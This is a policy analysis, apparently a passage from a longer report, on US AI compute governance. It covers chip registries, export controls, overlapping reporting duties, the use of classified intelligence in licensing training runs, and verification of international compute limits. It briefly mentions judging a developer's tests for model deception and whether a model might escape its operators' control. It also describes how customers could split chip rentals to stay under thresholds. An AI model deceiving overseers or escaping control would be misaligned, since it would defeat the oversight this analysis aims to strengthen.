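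A company code does not identify a cluster or a run. BIS could give each site a number, and the regulator could issue a number for each run when the developer gives notice of it. Cloud providers could then add the run number to their billing records, which already show chip-hours.

The regulator would need only the total number of chips at the site, not their serial numbers. BIS, however, should know where discarded chips went, since a chip written off as broken is easy to smuggle. Meta reported that faulty chips interrupted a 2024 training run on about 16,000 Nvidia chips more than 100 times in 54 days. At that rate, the 120,000-chip site would have about 5,000 such faults a year.

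### Which duties are law

The Chip Security Act is the closest proposal in Congress to a chip registry. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version for the House's annual defence bill in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips that shows whether someone has diverted them. One option is software that contacts a trusted server, which can use the delay in its reply to estimate how far away the chip is. Other options are an on-site inventory and a certificate from an American company that controls the chips.

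Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and require anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the data, but the text does not oblige it to. The text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States.

The duty to report diversion has weakened with each draft. The version introduced in the U.S. Senate gave Commerce 180 days to make licence holders report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or had gone to the wrong user. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gave Commerce a year to write a rule that "includes" a duty to report failed checks. Under Huizenga's amendment, the rule "may include" one. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections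 give a smuggler time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. That seems right, though Commerce could provide for surprise visits in the rule.

Lawmakers were considering three other chip bills for the same defence act:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat advanced chip sales more like arms sales and let Congress block licences for countries such as China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Lau and colleagues report that a revised text would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or renting them to it.
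- The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. It would press allies to stop servicing them in China.
- Lau and colleagues also list the BLADE Act among the bills whose language was circulating in November.

As these accounts describe them, AI OVERWATCH and MATCH deal with foreign buyers and suppliers, so they would add little to a record of chips in Texas.

News came out on 14 July that the Senate's draft defence bill was due to include AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and the Chip Security Act, as Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The Senate failed to open debate on the bill the same day, by 50 votes to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 1 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Congress was still considering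 the restrictions two days later, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

| Duty | Who files | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and shipping declarations for exported chips | Exporter | Law |
| Checks on the customers of overseas data centres | Data centre, through its supplier | Law since 19 November 2026 |
| Location checks and a record of exported chips | Designers, exporters, distributors | Bill; the record is optional |
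| Reports on large clusters in the United States | Owner | None since January 2025 |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Cloud company | Proposed in 2024, never final |
| Reports on large domestic sales and rentals of computing power | Seller or cloud company | In the 2024 Senate framework only |
| Reports on safety incidents | Developer | In the FRONTIER Act, still a bill |

### Two ways to measure one cluster

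The 2023 executive order applied its cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second to the machines in a single data centre, and owners had to report the site's location and total computing power. The 12 million limit in BIS's November 2026 rule is in a different unit, total processing performance (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the chips in the earlier examples, working on 16-bit numbers, that gives

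$$\text{TPP} = 1{,}000 \times 16 = 16{,}000.$$

The whole site therefore has a TPP of 1.92 billion, or 160 times BIS's limit for Chinese customers.

TPP has the advantage that it hardly changes with the type of number. Many AI chips perform twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so 1,000 × 16 and 2,000 × 8 both give 16,000. The executive order did not specify a bit length. A site with 60,000 such chips can perform 6 × 10^19 operations a second at 16 bits and 1.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits, so its owner could argue either that it had to report or that it did not.

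The order and BIS also define the boundaries of a cluster differently. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS counts "linked data centers" together if their networks let them work as a single pool. It would therefore count two linked sites with 60,000 chips each as 120,000 chips. Under the order's definition, the sites would be separate clusters, and neither would be reportable at 16-bit precision.

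Congress could avoid most of these disputes by having owners report how many chips of each model they have, where the chips are, and how fast the connections are. Each authority could then apply its own threshold to the same filing. If it later changed the threshold, owners would not have to file again.

### The 120,000-chip site in both systems

This example assumes that Congress passes Huizenga's text and also creates a safety regulator with the reporting duties of the 2024 Senate framework. It also assumes that the regulator uses the executive order's definition of a cluster, with speeds measured at 16 bits, and sets the same capacity threshold for sales. The table follows the Texas site through six separate events.

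| Event | Filed with BIS | Filed with the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The site buys 120,000 chips | Nothing | Seller reports the sale, owner reports the cluster |
| A developer starts a run of more than 10^26 FLOP | Nothing | Developer gives notice beforehand |
| The owner resells 30,000 chips to a company in Ohio | Nothing, unless the seller knows that they will leave the country | Nothing |
| The owner moves 30,000 chips to its own site in Malaysia | Shipping declaration, monthly reports, location checks | Nothing |
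| A Chinese-owned company rents 1,000 chips in Texas | Nothing, unless the owner knows of a forbidden use such as weapons work | Nothing |
| The same company rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia | Licence application before the supplier sends more chips | Nothing |

After the resale, the Texas site has 90,000 chips and a capacity of 9 × 10^19 operations a second, so it drops out of the regulator's records, and the buyer in Ohio never appears in them. Yet at 40% efficiency the buyer's 30,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 96 days. The developer would still have to give notice of that run, but if it didn't, neither authority would have a record of the chips that could raise suspicion.

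Neither authority would catch the rental in Texas. BIS's rule applies to exports, and these chips never left the country. The regulator looks for large runs, and 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS might reasonably assume that the regulator knows who uses domestic data centres, while the regulator might assume that BIS keeps track of Chinese companies. The abandoned identity checks on foreign cloud customers would have covered this case.

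A customer can also split its rentals among providers. If it rents 700 chips from each of five overseas providers, each supplies a TPP of 11.2 million, just under BIS's limit. Together the 3,500 chips could perform 10^25 operations in 83 days. BIS's rule adds the five sites together if they work as a pool, but no provider can see what the customer rents from the other four. Ansari argues that customer checks generally work within one provider but fail across several. He cites a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold. At 40% efficiency, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, so a provider might send a warning at 35 million. A shared customer code would let a registry add up smaller totals from several providers.

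Double filing would mostly affect American companies with sites abroad. If the new law applied to them wherever they train, the owner of a large Malaysian site would report the same chips to BIS every month and to the regulator in its cluster reports. The owner would also collect two sets of facts about each customer, though a single form could cover both. BIS wants to know who owns or controls the customer, and Holland & Knight notes that the BIS rule can apply even to a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company. The regulator wants to know who is responsible for the training run.

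Safety incidents could produce even more duplicate reports. The FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to the Commerce Department. The House's defence bill includes a separate programme for AI incidents at the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk. Crowell & Moring describes a planned bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down AI systems after certain catastrophic incidents.

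### Ways to connect the records

The United States already has a shared registry for exports in general, with separate access rights. Exporters file one electronic declaration for a shipment, which the Census Bureau uses for trade statistics and Customs and BIS use for enforcement. The declaration gives quantities and recipients but no serial numbers for chips, so Congress would have to add those and extend the system to domestic sales.

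Another option is to have one agency collect information for both. The Paperwork Reduction Act already lets the White House budget office choose one agency to gather information for two or more. That would help with filings that either agency can require, but it could not create a duty to report domestic clusters.

Agencies can also write a joint rule. In 2011 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, adopted Form PF, a confidential report on hedge funds and other private funds. The next year the CFTC let firms that both agencies regulated file it in place of parts of the CFTC's own form. Changing the joint sections has been slow. The agencies proposed amendments in August 2022 and adopted them in February 2024. By September 2025 they had postponed the compliance date three times, the third time to October 2026. Changes to a chip registry cannot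 take four years each, which is another reason to collect raw facts and leave the thresholds to each agency.

Memoranda of understanding are quicker to adopt because they don't require rulemaking, but agencies easily neglect them. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office counted 71 agreements between the federal agencies responsible for food safety and found that weak tracking had made some ineffective. The Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Agriculture were both inspecting the same 1,451 food plants.

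A law could require each authority to accept reports filed with the other, but this may do little to reduce duplicate filing until the two agree on a format. Federal cyber incident reporting is an example. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. To limit duplication, Congress exempted companies that have sent another agency substantially the same information in a similar time, but only if the two agencies have an agreement and a way to share reports. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security reported that 22 federal agencies were administering 45 separate requirements to report cyber incidents. CISA published its draft rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final one.

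BIS should probably run a single registry of chips and sites that the regulator can search. The regulator would keep the records of training runs and link them to the registry by site number. Congress should require the agencies by statute to share information and use common identifiers, leaving only technical details to a memorandum. If the agencies miss the deadline for a common form, a company's filing with either one should count as filing with both.

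### Confidentiality and cost

A foreign government that obtained a complete registry would learn where America's most valuable computers are. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers who broke a chip's security mechanism might locate chips in sensitive government and business systems, or disable them. The warning about disabling chips applies more to the Senate bill than to Huizenga's text, which says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch. Any registry would carry the location risk, even one that companies fill in by hand.

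Separate access rights would limit the damage. A safety examiner could see a site's capacity but not the chips' serial numbers, and a BIS agent could see who owns the chips but not the developer's training plan. The registry should log every search, and it could leave out military sites or keep them in a classified section. Huizenga's amendment would apply ECRA's confidentiality rules to the chip record. Those rules were written for export enforcement, so a new statute should expressly allow BIS to share the record with the regulator and require the regulator to protect it in the same way.

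Reporting costs matter mainly for smaller companies. Ten compliance employees at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which the 120,000-chip site would earn in about half a day at $2 per chip-hour. A cloud company with 750 chips would earn about $13 million a year, so the same team would cost it almost a quarter of its revenue. Small providers should be able to file a short automatic report from their billing systems.

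Manufacturers could supply some of the data. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* describes Fleet Intelligence, a system Nvidia developed to help detect diverted chips. The registry could start from such records, but BIS should check them, because a manufacturer may be reluctant to report a smuggled chip when doing so implicates one of its customers.

### Whether two watchers catch more

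Some overlap may be useful. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication makes government more reliable, as spare parts do in a machine. If each of two authorities independently failed to notice 30% of undeclared clusters, both would miss only 9%:

$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09.$$

The calculation works only if the two authorities' mistakes are independent. If both rely on the same company's report, a false report will deceive both, and the share they miss stays at 30%. People also tend to work less carefully when they expect somebody else to check. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, warned in 2004 that adding guards can make a site less safe for this reason.

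The SEC's failure to catch Bernard Madoff shows that a second overseer may add little. According to the agency's inspector general, two SEC offices examined his firm at the same time, and neither discovered his fraud. The offices were unaware of each other's examinations until Madoff told one team that the other had already asked for the same information.

Congress can keep the benefit of a second overseer without making companies file everything twice if it gives the regulator a different source of evidence. A site with 120,000 chips uses well over 100 megawatts, so its electricity supplier knows about it. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable now for finding large sites, and adds that infrared images can reveal undeclared ones. Neither method can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing without further evidence, and he found no study of how often power monitoring produces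 false alarms. But the regulator would only need a list of large sites to compare with the registry. If a site in Ohio used 50 megawatts and had no entry, someone would have to visit it, and the statute should specify which agency does so and how soon.

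## Using classified intelligence in a civilian regulator

A chip registry and electricity records would help a safety regulator find large computing sites in the United States. They would reveal little about what a foreign government is building, which customers are fronts, or who is trying to steal a developer's models. Intelligence agencies collect that kind of information and classify most of it, so a civilian regulator would need a way to use classified information in decisions it has to explain in public.

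### What the regulator would need secrets for

A regulator needs to know about foreign clusters to judge how long it can delay a domestic training run without letting a foreign developer finish first. Suppose it takes 60 days to review each run above 10^26 FLOP, and an American site with 120,000 chips then needs 24 days to complete one. The American developer would finish 84 days after applying. If a foreign developer started a run of the same size on the day of the application, it would need 96 days with 30,000 similar chips and would finish second. With 60,000 chips, it would need only 48 days and would finish first. Satellite images and intercepted messages may be the only way to find out how large the foreign cluster is.

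Intelligence estimates of a rival's capabilities can be badly wrong. In June 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, with better satellite photographs, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. An AI regulator would need staff who can question estimates of foreign computing power, especially since opponents of strict rules will cite the highest figure.

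Classified intelligence can also matter to decisions about individual customers and sites. A cloud company can check a customer's registration papers, but an intelligence agency may be the only body that knows the customer buys chips for a smuggling network or works for a foreign army. Warnings of model theft are also likely to come from intelligence agencies. In a June 2026 memo, President Trump told them to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). If the regulator doesn't know that a foreign intelligence service is attacking a particular brand of network equipment, it may license a site that relies on that equipment.

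### Clearances, secure rooms and control by the source

An official needs a security clearance and a work-related reason to read a classified document. In late 2024, the government took about eight months to process a typical top-secret clearance. At the growth rate used earlier, the largest training runs would more than double in size while a new examiner waited for one. Normally, only American citizens can get a clearance, which excludes many AI researchers.

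The president also has power over examiners who already have a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals can't second-guess the denial of a clearance. An administration that disliked an examiner's work could therefore remove him from every case involving classified information by withdrawing his clearance.

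The most sensitive material stays in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, where phones are banned. A model evaluator who works at a developer's office would have to travel to one of these rooms to read a report and leave any notes there. Even security agencies can have trouble with access to each other's material, as with the Bureau of Industry and Security's classified reports on foreign buyers.

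Permission to read a classified document doesn't give a regulator the right to use it. The agency that produced the document can mark it so that nobody may pass it on without its consent, usually to protect an informant or a method of interception that a single accurate detail can expose. But a regulator has to give reasons for a refusal, and a court will ask whether the evidence supports them. Intelligence agencies can help by writing a less sensitive summary that the regulator may share, if they are willing to take the time.

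### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own cleared staff

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs people with security clearances and decides for itself what classified intelligence means for its rules. It handles several kinds of protected information. Restricted Data covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them, and the law treats it as classified from the moment it is created. Other national security information becomes classified when an official decides that disclosing it would do harm. Safeguards Information, which describes a nuclear plant's defenses against sabotage, is not classified. A plant's security manager can read it without a clearance, but must pass a background check and need it for the job.

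The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses classified intelligence to decide what kind of attack a nuclear plant must be able to repel. Its analysts with security clearances read reports from the intelligence agencies and the FBI about terrorists' numbers, weapons and methods, and recommend a standard. The commissioners settle disagreements by majority vote, and no intelligence agency has a veto. The public rule describes the attackers in general terms, and the plants receive the details as protected information.

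In 2006, GAO found that the analysts who assessed the threat to nuclear plants had also taken comments from the nuclear industry on their draft, and had then removed some of the weapons from it. GAO couldn't establish that the comments had caused the change, but it recommended that a different office handle the industry's comments.

The method would suit a rule on protecting model weights. The public rule could require developers to keep out a foreign intelligence service, and the regulator could describe the service's known techniques to a few vetted security staff at each developer. The NRC also has a useful procedure for disputes, which requires anyone who relies on classified evidence in a licensing hearing to file an unclassified version that is as complete as security allows.

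### The intelligence assessment for foreign investments

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. When a buyer files a notice, the Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to assess the threat the buyer poses. The director is a nonvoting member of the committee and by statute has no policy role beyond this analysis. Congress evidently wanted the person who supplies the evidence to have no stake in the outcome.

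The member departments then compare the threat with what the buyer would gain access to. They see the classified assessment, but the buyer doesn't. They have 45 days for a first review and 45 more for an investigation. They can approve the deal or negotiate conditions, but if they want to block it or can't agree, the case goes to the president, who has 15 days. The process can take 105 days without extensions, long enough for the 120,000-chip site to finish four runs of 10^26 operations.

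In December 2024 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could not agree whether Japan's Nippon Steel should be allowed to buy U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the purchase the next month, and President Trump allowed it in June 2025 on conditions that included giving the government a special share. The buyer was the same both times, so the threat assessment probably mattered less than who was president. That may be acceptable for one company's sale, but AI developers would find it hard to plan training runs if every dispute between departments went to the White House.

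### The security review of telecommunications licences

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses companies to carry calls and data between the United States and other countries. When an applicant has substantial foreign ownership, the FCC generally asks a committee of security departments for advice. The attorney general leads the committee, which also includes the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security. The Director of National Intelligence supplies a threat assessment.

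Under a 2020 executive order, the committee has 120 days to review an application once the applicant has answered its questions, and 90 more if standard conditions can't remove the risk. The departments try to agree. If they can't, they vote, and the attorney general breaks a tie. The committee can recommend that the FCC grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it. It may support its recommendation with classified evidence, which the commissioners can read. The commissioners make the final decision by majority vote, but in practice they have deferred heavily to the committee on security.

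China Mobile applied in 2011. The security departments took until July 2018 to recommend refusal, and the FCC refused unanimously ten months later. The 2020 order added deadlines partly because of such delays. In 2021, the FCC revoked the licence of another Chinese carrier, China Telecom. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the revocation a year later without needing the government's classified evidence. The company had received the FCC's reasons and answered them in writing, and the court thought that was enough.

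The Federal Communications Commission's procedure is the closest model for training licences, because a civilian body decides under its own statute after hearing from security departments that have seen the classified intelligence. But a commission without its own analysts may approve whatever those departments recommend. A safety regulator should combine this procedure with a small staff who hold security clearances, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's.

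### What the government must tell a company

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near a Navy training site. CFIUS stopped construction, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The company had seen none of the evidence against it. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process.

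Before the president blocks a company's deal, the government must tell the company what it intends to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Federal law bars courts from reviewing the president's decision, but *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014) explains that a company can still challenge the procedure under the Constitution. A commentary on JD Supra noted that the ruling left unclear whether the company should be able to reply during the review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) or only before the president decides.

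Ralls won a limited victory. The court let the government withhold the classified evidence, and the company's right to be heard depended on its having already bought the wind farms. The law firm Morgan Lewis quotes the court's view that Ralls's property rights "fully vested upon the completion of the transaction". Most foreign buyers notify the committee before they close a deal, according to another analysis on JD Supra, so they have a weaker claim.

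When the case went back to the lower court, the government handed over a large amount of unclassified evidence and claimed executive privilege over parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. Evidently, it could have explained much more at the start than it did.

### How this would work for a refused training licence

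A developer whose licence was revoked could probably rely on *Ralls*, but a first-time applicant would have a weaker case. The Supreme Court held in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that due process protects a benefit only if the law gives somebody a legitimate claim to it. A statute that entitles every qualified developer to a licence might create such a claim, but one that leaves the choice to the regulator probably would not. An applicant's ownership of the 120,000 chips doesn't guarantee it due process, because it could still use them for smaller runs. Congress should give every applicant the *Ralls* rights and specify that they apply before the final decision.

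Suppose a developer applies to train a model at the site, and the Director of National Intelligence reports, based on an intercepted call, that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of the developer's engineers. The regulator's cleared staff ask for a version they can share. The agency that intercepted the call agrees to release only one sentence, that a foreign service may have access through a member of staff. The regulator's inspectors have found that any of 40 engineers, acting alone, can copy the model's weights.

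The regulator tells the developer that it intends to refuse the licence, and sends it the sentence about a spy and the full inspection report. The developer can't disprove the claim about a spy, but it can require two people to approve every copy and limit access to ten engineers. If the inspectors are satisfied, the regulator can grant the licence on those conditions. If not, it can refuse because the precautions are inadequate, and defend most of its decision with evidence that both the developer and a judge have seen.

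| Evidence against the application | What the developer should get | What a judge should get |
|---|---|---|
| Failed security inspection | The full report | The same report |
| Export records showing that a supplier dealt with smugglers | The relevant facts, without other companies' trade secrets | The original records |
| Informant's report that a customer is a front for a foreign army | The customer's name and the general allegation, if the source agency agrees | The original, in private |
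| Satellite estimate of a rival's computing power | An unclassified summary, if the regulator relied on it | The original, in private |

Sometimes the regulator will have no evidence it can share with the developer. For these cases, Congress could let the developer choose a lawyer with a security clearance, who would read the evidence and challenge it before a judge, as courts have allowed for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. The lawyer couldn't discuss the secrets with the client, so if the evidence was a suspicious login from Shenzhen, for example, the lawyer couldn't ask whether an employee had been there on holiday. But the lawyer could press the government to disclose more, which would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when it received no written explanation.

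### The case for letting security agencies decide

Some officials would keep these decisions with the agencies that collect the intelligence and let a safety body advise them. Security departments already review export licences, and they can act without persuading another agency to share classified intelligence. Fewer people would see the evidence, so leaks would be less likely. An agency that follows foreign hackers every day may also understand the danger better than a regulator that sees only a summary.

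The government already uses this arrangement for voluntary model testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The order requires him to consult several officials on this decision, but Commerce is not one of them and is consulted only on the programme as a whole. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to all AI models, but he did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

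Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified test makes it harder for adversaries to learn which attacks the government can detect. She objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the GAO no role, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently. A developer might tolerate this in a voluntary programme, but if a regulator used the same secret threshold to decide whether the developer could train a model, the developer wouldn't know what to build or how to show that it had been treated unfairly.

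Competition between agencies has also affected who can see test results. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who imposed the June halt on CAISI's public reports. Some officials thought the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. OpenAI and other companies argued that CAISI should keep its power.

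Civilian testers can work with classified information if other agencies cooperate. CAISI's task force on national security testing includes the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Energy, and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

Security agencies should decide whether a customer works for a foreign army, because they have the evidence and the expertise. They have no similar advantage in judging whether a developer's tests for deception are sound, or whether a model might escape its operators' control. An agency that uses hacking tools for espionage may also want powerful models to exist. For most training licences, the regulator should make the decision with advice from security agencies.

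### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the SEC. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

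Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks advise from outside. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of Politico's reporting on the charter, also lists officials from the NSA and the health department.

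The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It will study dangers to finance, energy, transport, water supplies and other services, along with standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that the force would leave managing AI risks mainly to the industry, according to Hindustan Times' report on Clayton's appointment.

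The task force has no power to license training runs or models. According to Financial Express, it coordinates policy and recommends better responses to incidents under existing legal authorities. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton would have or whether he would review advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. The Justice Department formed its own task force in November to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign agents, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

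Clayton's two roles are in tension because the law keeps the Director of National Intelligence out of policy in reviews of foreign investment, but here he leads the group that will recommend policy. He would also be an odd choice to run inspections. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a provision stating that his office has no police, subpoena or law-enforcement powers. Another section of the bill concerns a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department, which might give BIS and CAISI a better channel to the intelligence agencies.

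Wiles can extend the force's work or transfer its functions to an agency. A transfer could give a new office Clayton's coordinating role, but the office would still need Congress to grant it any power to refuse a training run.

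## National counterparts for verifying international agreements

If the United States and other countries agreed to limit training runs or chips, each government would have to convince the others that its companies were complying. Intelligence agencies can find large foreign clusters, but they often can't tell what the owners do with them. Arms-control agreements deal with this by having each state appoint a national body to collect declarations from companies, keep accounts, admit inspectors and answer for discrepancies.

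An international agency would struggle to verify an agreement alone. Treaties bind governments, and a foreign inspector has no right to enter a private building in Texas, so a body with power under American law has to make the owner file reports and admit inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires every member to name a national authority as its contact point. The standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, likewise requires a state to run its own accounting system for nuclear material.

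### One cluster, from declaration to inspection

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every cluster above 10^19 operations a second. The owner of a site in Texas sends the national body an annual declaration of the site's location, power supply, number of chips and largest training runs. The owner bought 120,000 chips and has scrapped 5,000 faulty ones, so the site should have 115,000.

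The national body compares these figures with the seller's records, the site's electricity use and the notices that developers filed before training. It asks the owner about anything that doesn't match. Then it removes trade secrets that the agreement doesn't cover and adds the site to the national declaration, which goes to an international agency or, under a two-country agreement, to the other government.

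The foreign side makes its own comparison, using satellite images and perhaps a declaration from the country that made the chips. If it wants to inspect the site, it notifies the national body. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, most declared industrial plants get two to five days' notice. An owner could hardly remove 115,000 chips unnoticed in that time, but could stop a forbidden training run in seconds.

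Officials from the national body escort the inspectors and agree with them on which rooms they may enter. The inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 1,200 of the 115,000 chips are missing, the chance of picking at least one of them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1{,}200}{115{,}000}\right)^{300} \approx 0.96.$$

Once they find a gap, the inspectors ask for a full count. Nuclear inspectors call a shortfall "material unaccounted for", and the calculation for chips is the same:

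$$120{,}000 - 5{,}000 - 113{,}800 = 1{,}200.$$

The national body has to explain where the 1,200 chips are. If the owner claims a repair firm in Ohio has them, officials can visit the firm to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer another member's request for clarification, and an AI agreement could set a similar deadline. If the national body can't find the chips, the two governments have a dispute.

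Whether 1,200 missing chips matter depends on what the agreement forbids. At the efficiency assumed throughout, they could perform 10^24 operations in 24 days but would need about 66 years for 10^27.

### What the proposals would require

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. They sort the proposed measures into those that keep monitored sites within the rules, those that bring every new chip under monitoring, and those that find hidden sites. Seven proposals include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Six allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another party suspects. Four would require an authority's approval before certain training runs.

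A national body would have to take part in nearly all of this, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine who would run the system. They also leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

Only four of the proposals set numerical limits on training: a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues to prevent premature superintelligence, the "pause button" of Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last two columns of the table use this report's usual assumptions about chip speed and efficiency.

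| Proposal | Training banned above | Oversight of training starts at | Time for the 120,000-chip site to reach the ban | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 6 hours | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No lower level | 2.4 days | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 months | 8 years |
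| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 months | 8 years |

Inspectors who visited the Texas site every few months could arrive before a forbidden run ended if the limit were 10^27 FLOP, but with a limit of 10^24, the developer could finish before they set out. Stricter limits would therefore require inspectors or monitoring equipment at the site all the time, and a much larger national body. Scher and colleagues also propose monitoring any group of more than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so universities and small companies would have to file declarations too.

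Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre also set limits on processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second respectively. The Texas site can perform 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second at full speed, which exceeds both limits. A national body might therefore have to make an existing site reduce its capacity as well as report it.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would write common safety standards and check that countries followed them. A second agreement would let countries import large numbers of advanced chips only if the agency had found their domestic regulation adequate. The United States would fail that test today because it has almost no domestic regulation of training runs. Belfield expects such an agency to consist of American allies at first, without China.

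He also distinguishes an agency that inspects companies and data centres, as the IAEA inspects reactors, from one that certifies whole countries, as international aviation bodies do. Under the country-based approach, foreign officials would mostly examine the national regulator itself. They would check whether it had enough qualified staff, found violations and punished them, so an office that only forwarded forms would not be enough.

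### What inspectors could verify now

An international inspector would want independent evidence in addition to the self-reported compute figures that European and American rules have relied on. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, and the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed.

| Claim in the declaration | How an inspector could check it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
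| The site has 115,000 chips | Visit and check serial numbers | Ready now |
| The site uses a stated amount of power | Read the electricity meters | Ready now, but doesn't identify AI training |
| An exported chip is in Malaysia | Time its replies to trusted servers | Near-term |
| A run used 9 × 10^26 operations | Read a secure counter on each chip | Needs research |
| The developer trained the model as described | Repeat parts of the training | Needs research |

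Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for the location check, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

During a training run, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals and give the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. To check the run, the inspectors would later choose two successive copies, repeat the training between them on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the result matched. Nobody has yet shown that this method would catch a developer determined to cheat.

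Ansari estimated in April 2026 that secure counters could be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034 if work started immediately. He thinks the concentration of chipmaking, which would let a few governments require such counters, could weaken by about 2032 or last until about 2036. An agreement signed before the counters are in wide use would have to rely mainly on counting chips and watching sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors can always fall back on the cruder method of turning chips off and repeatedly checking that they stay off.

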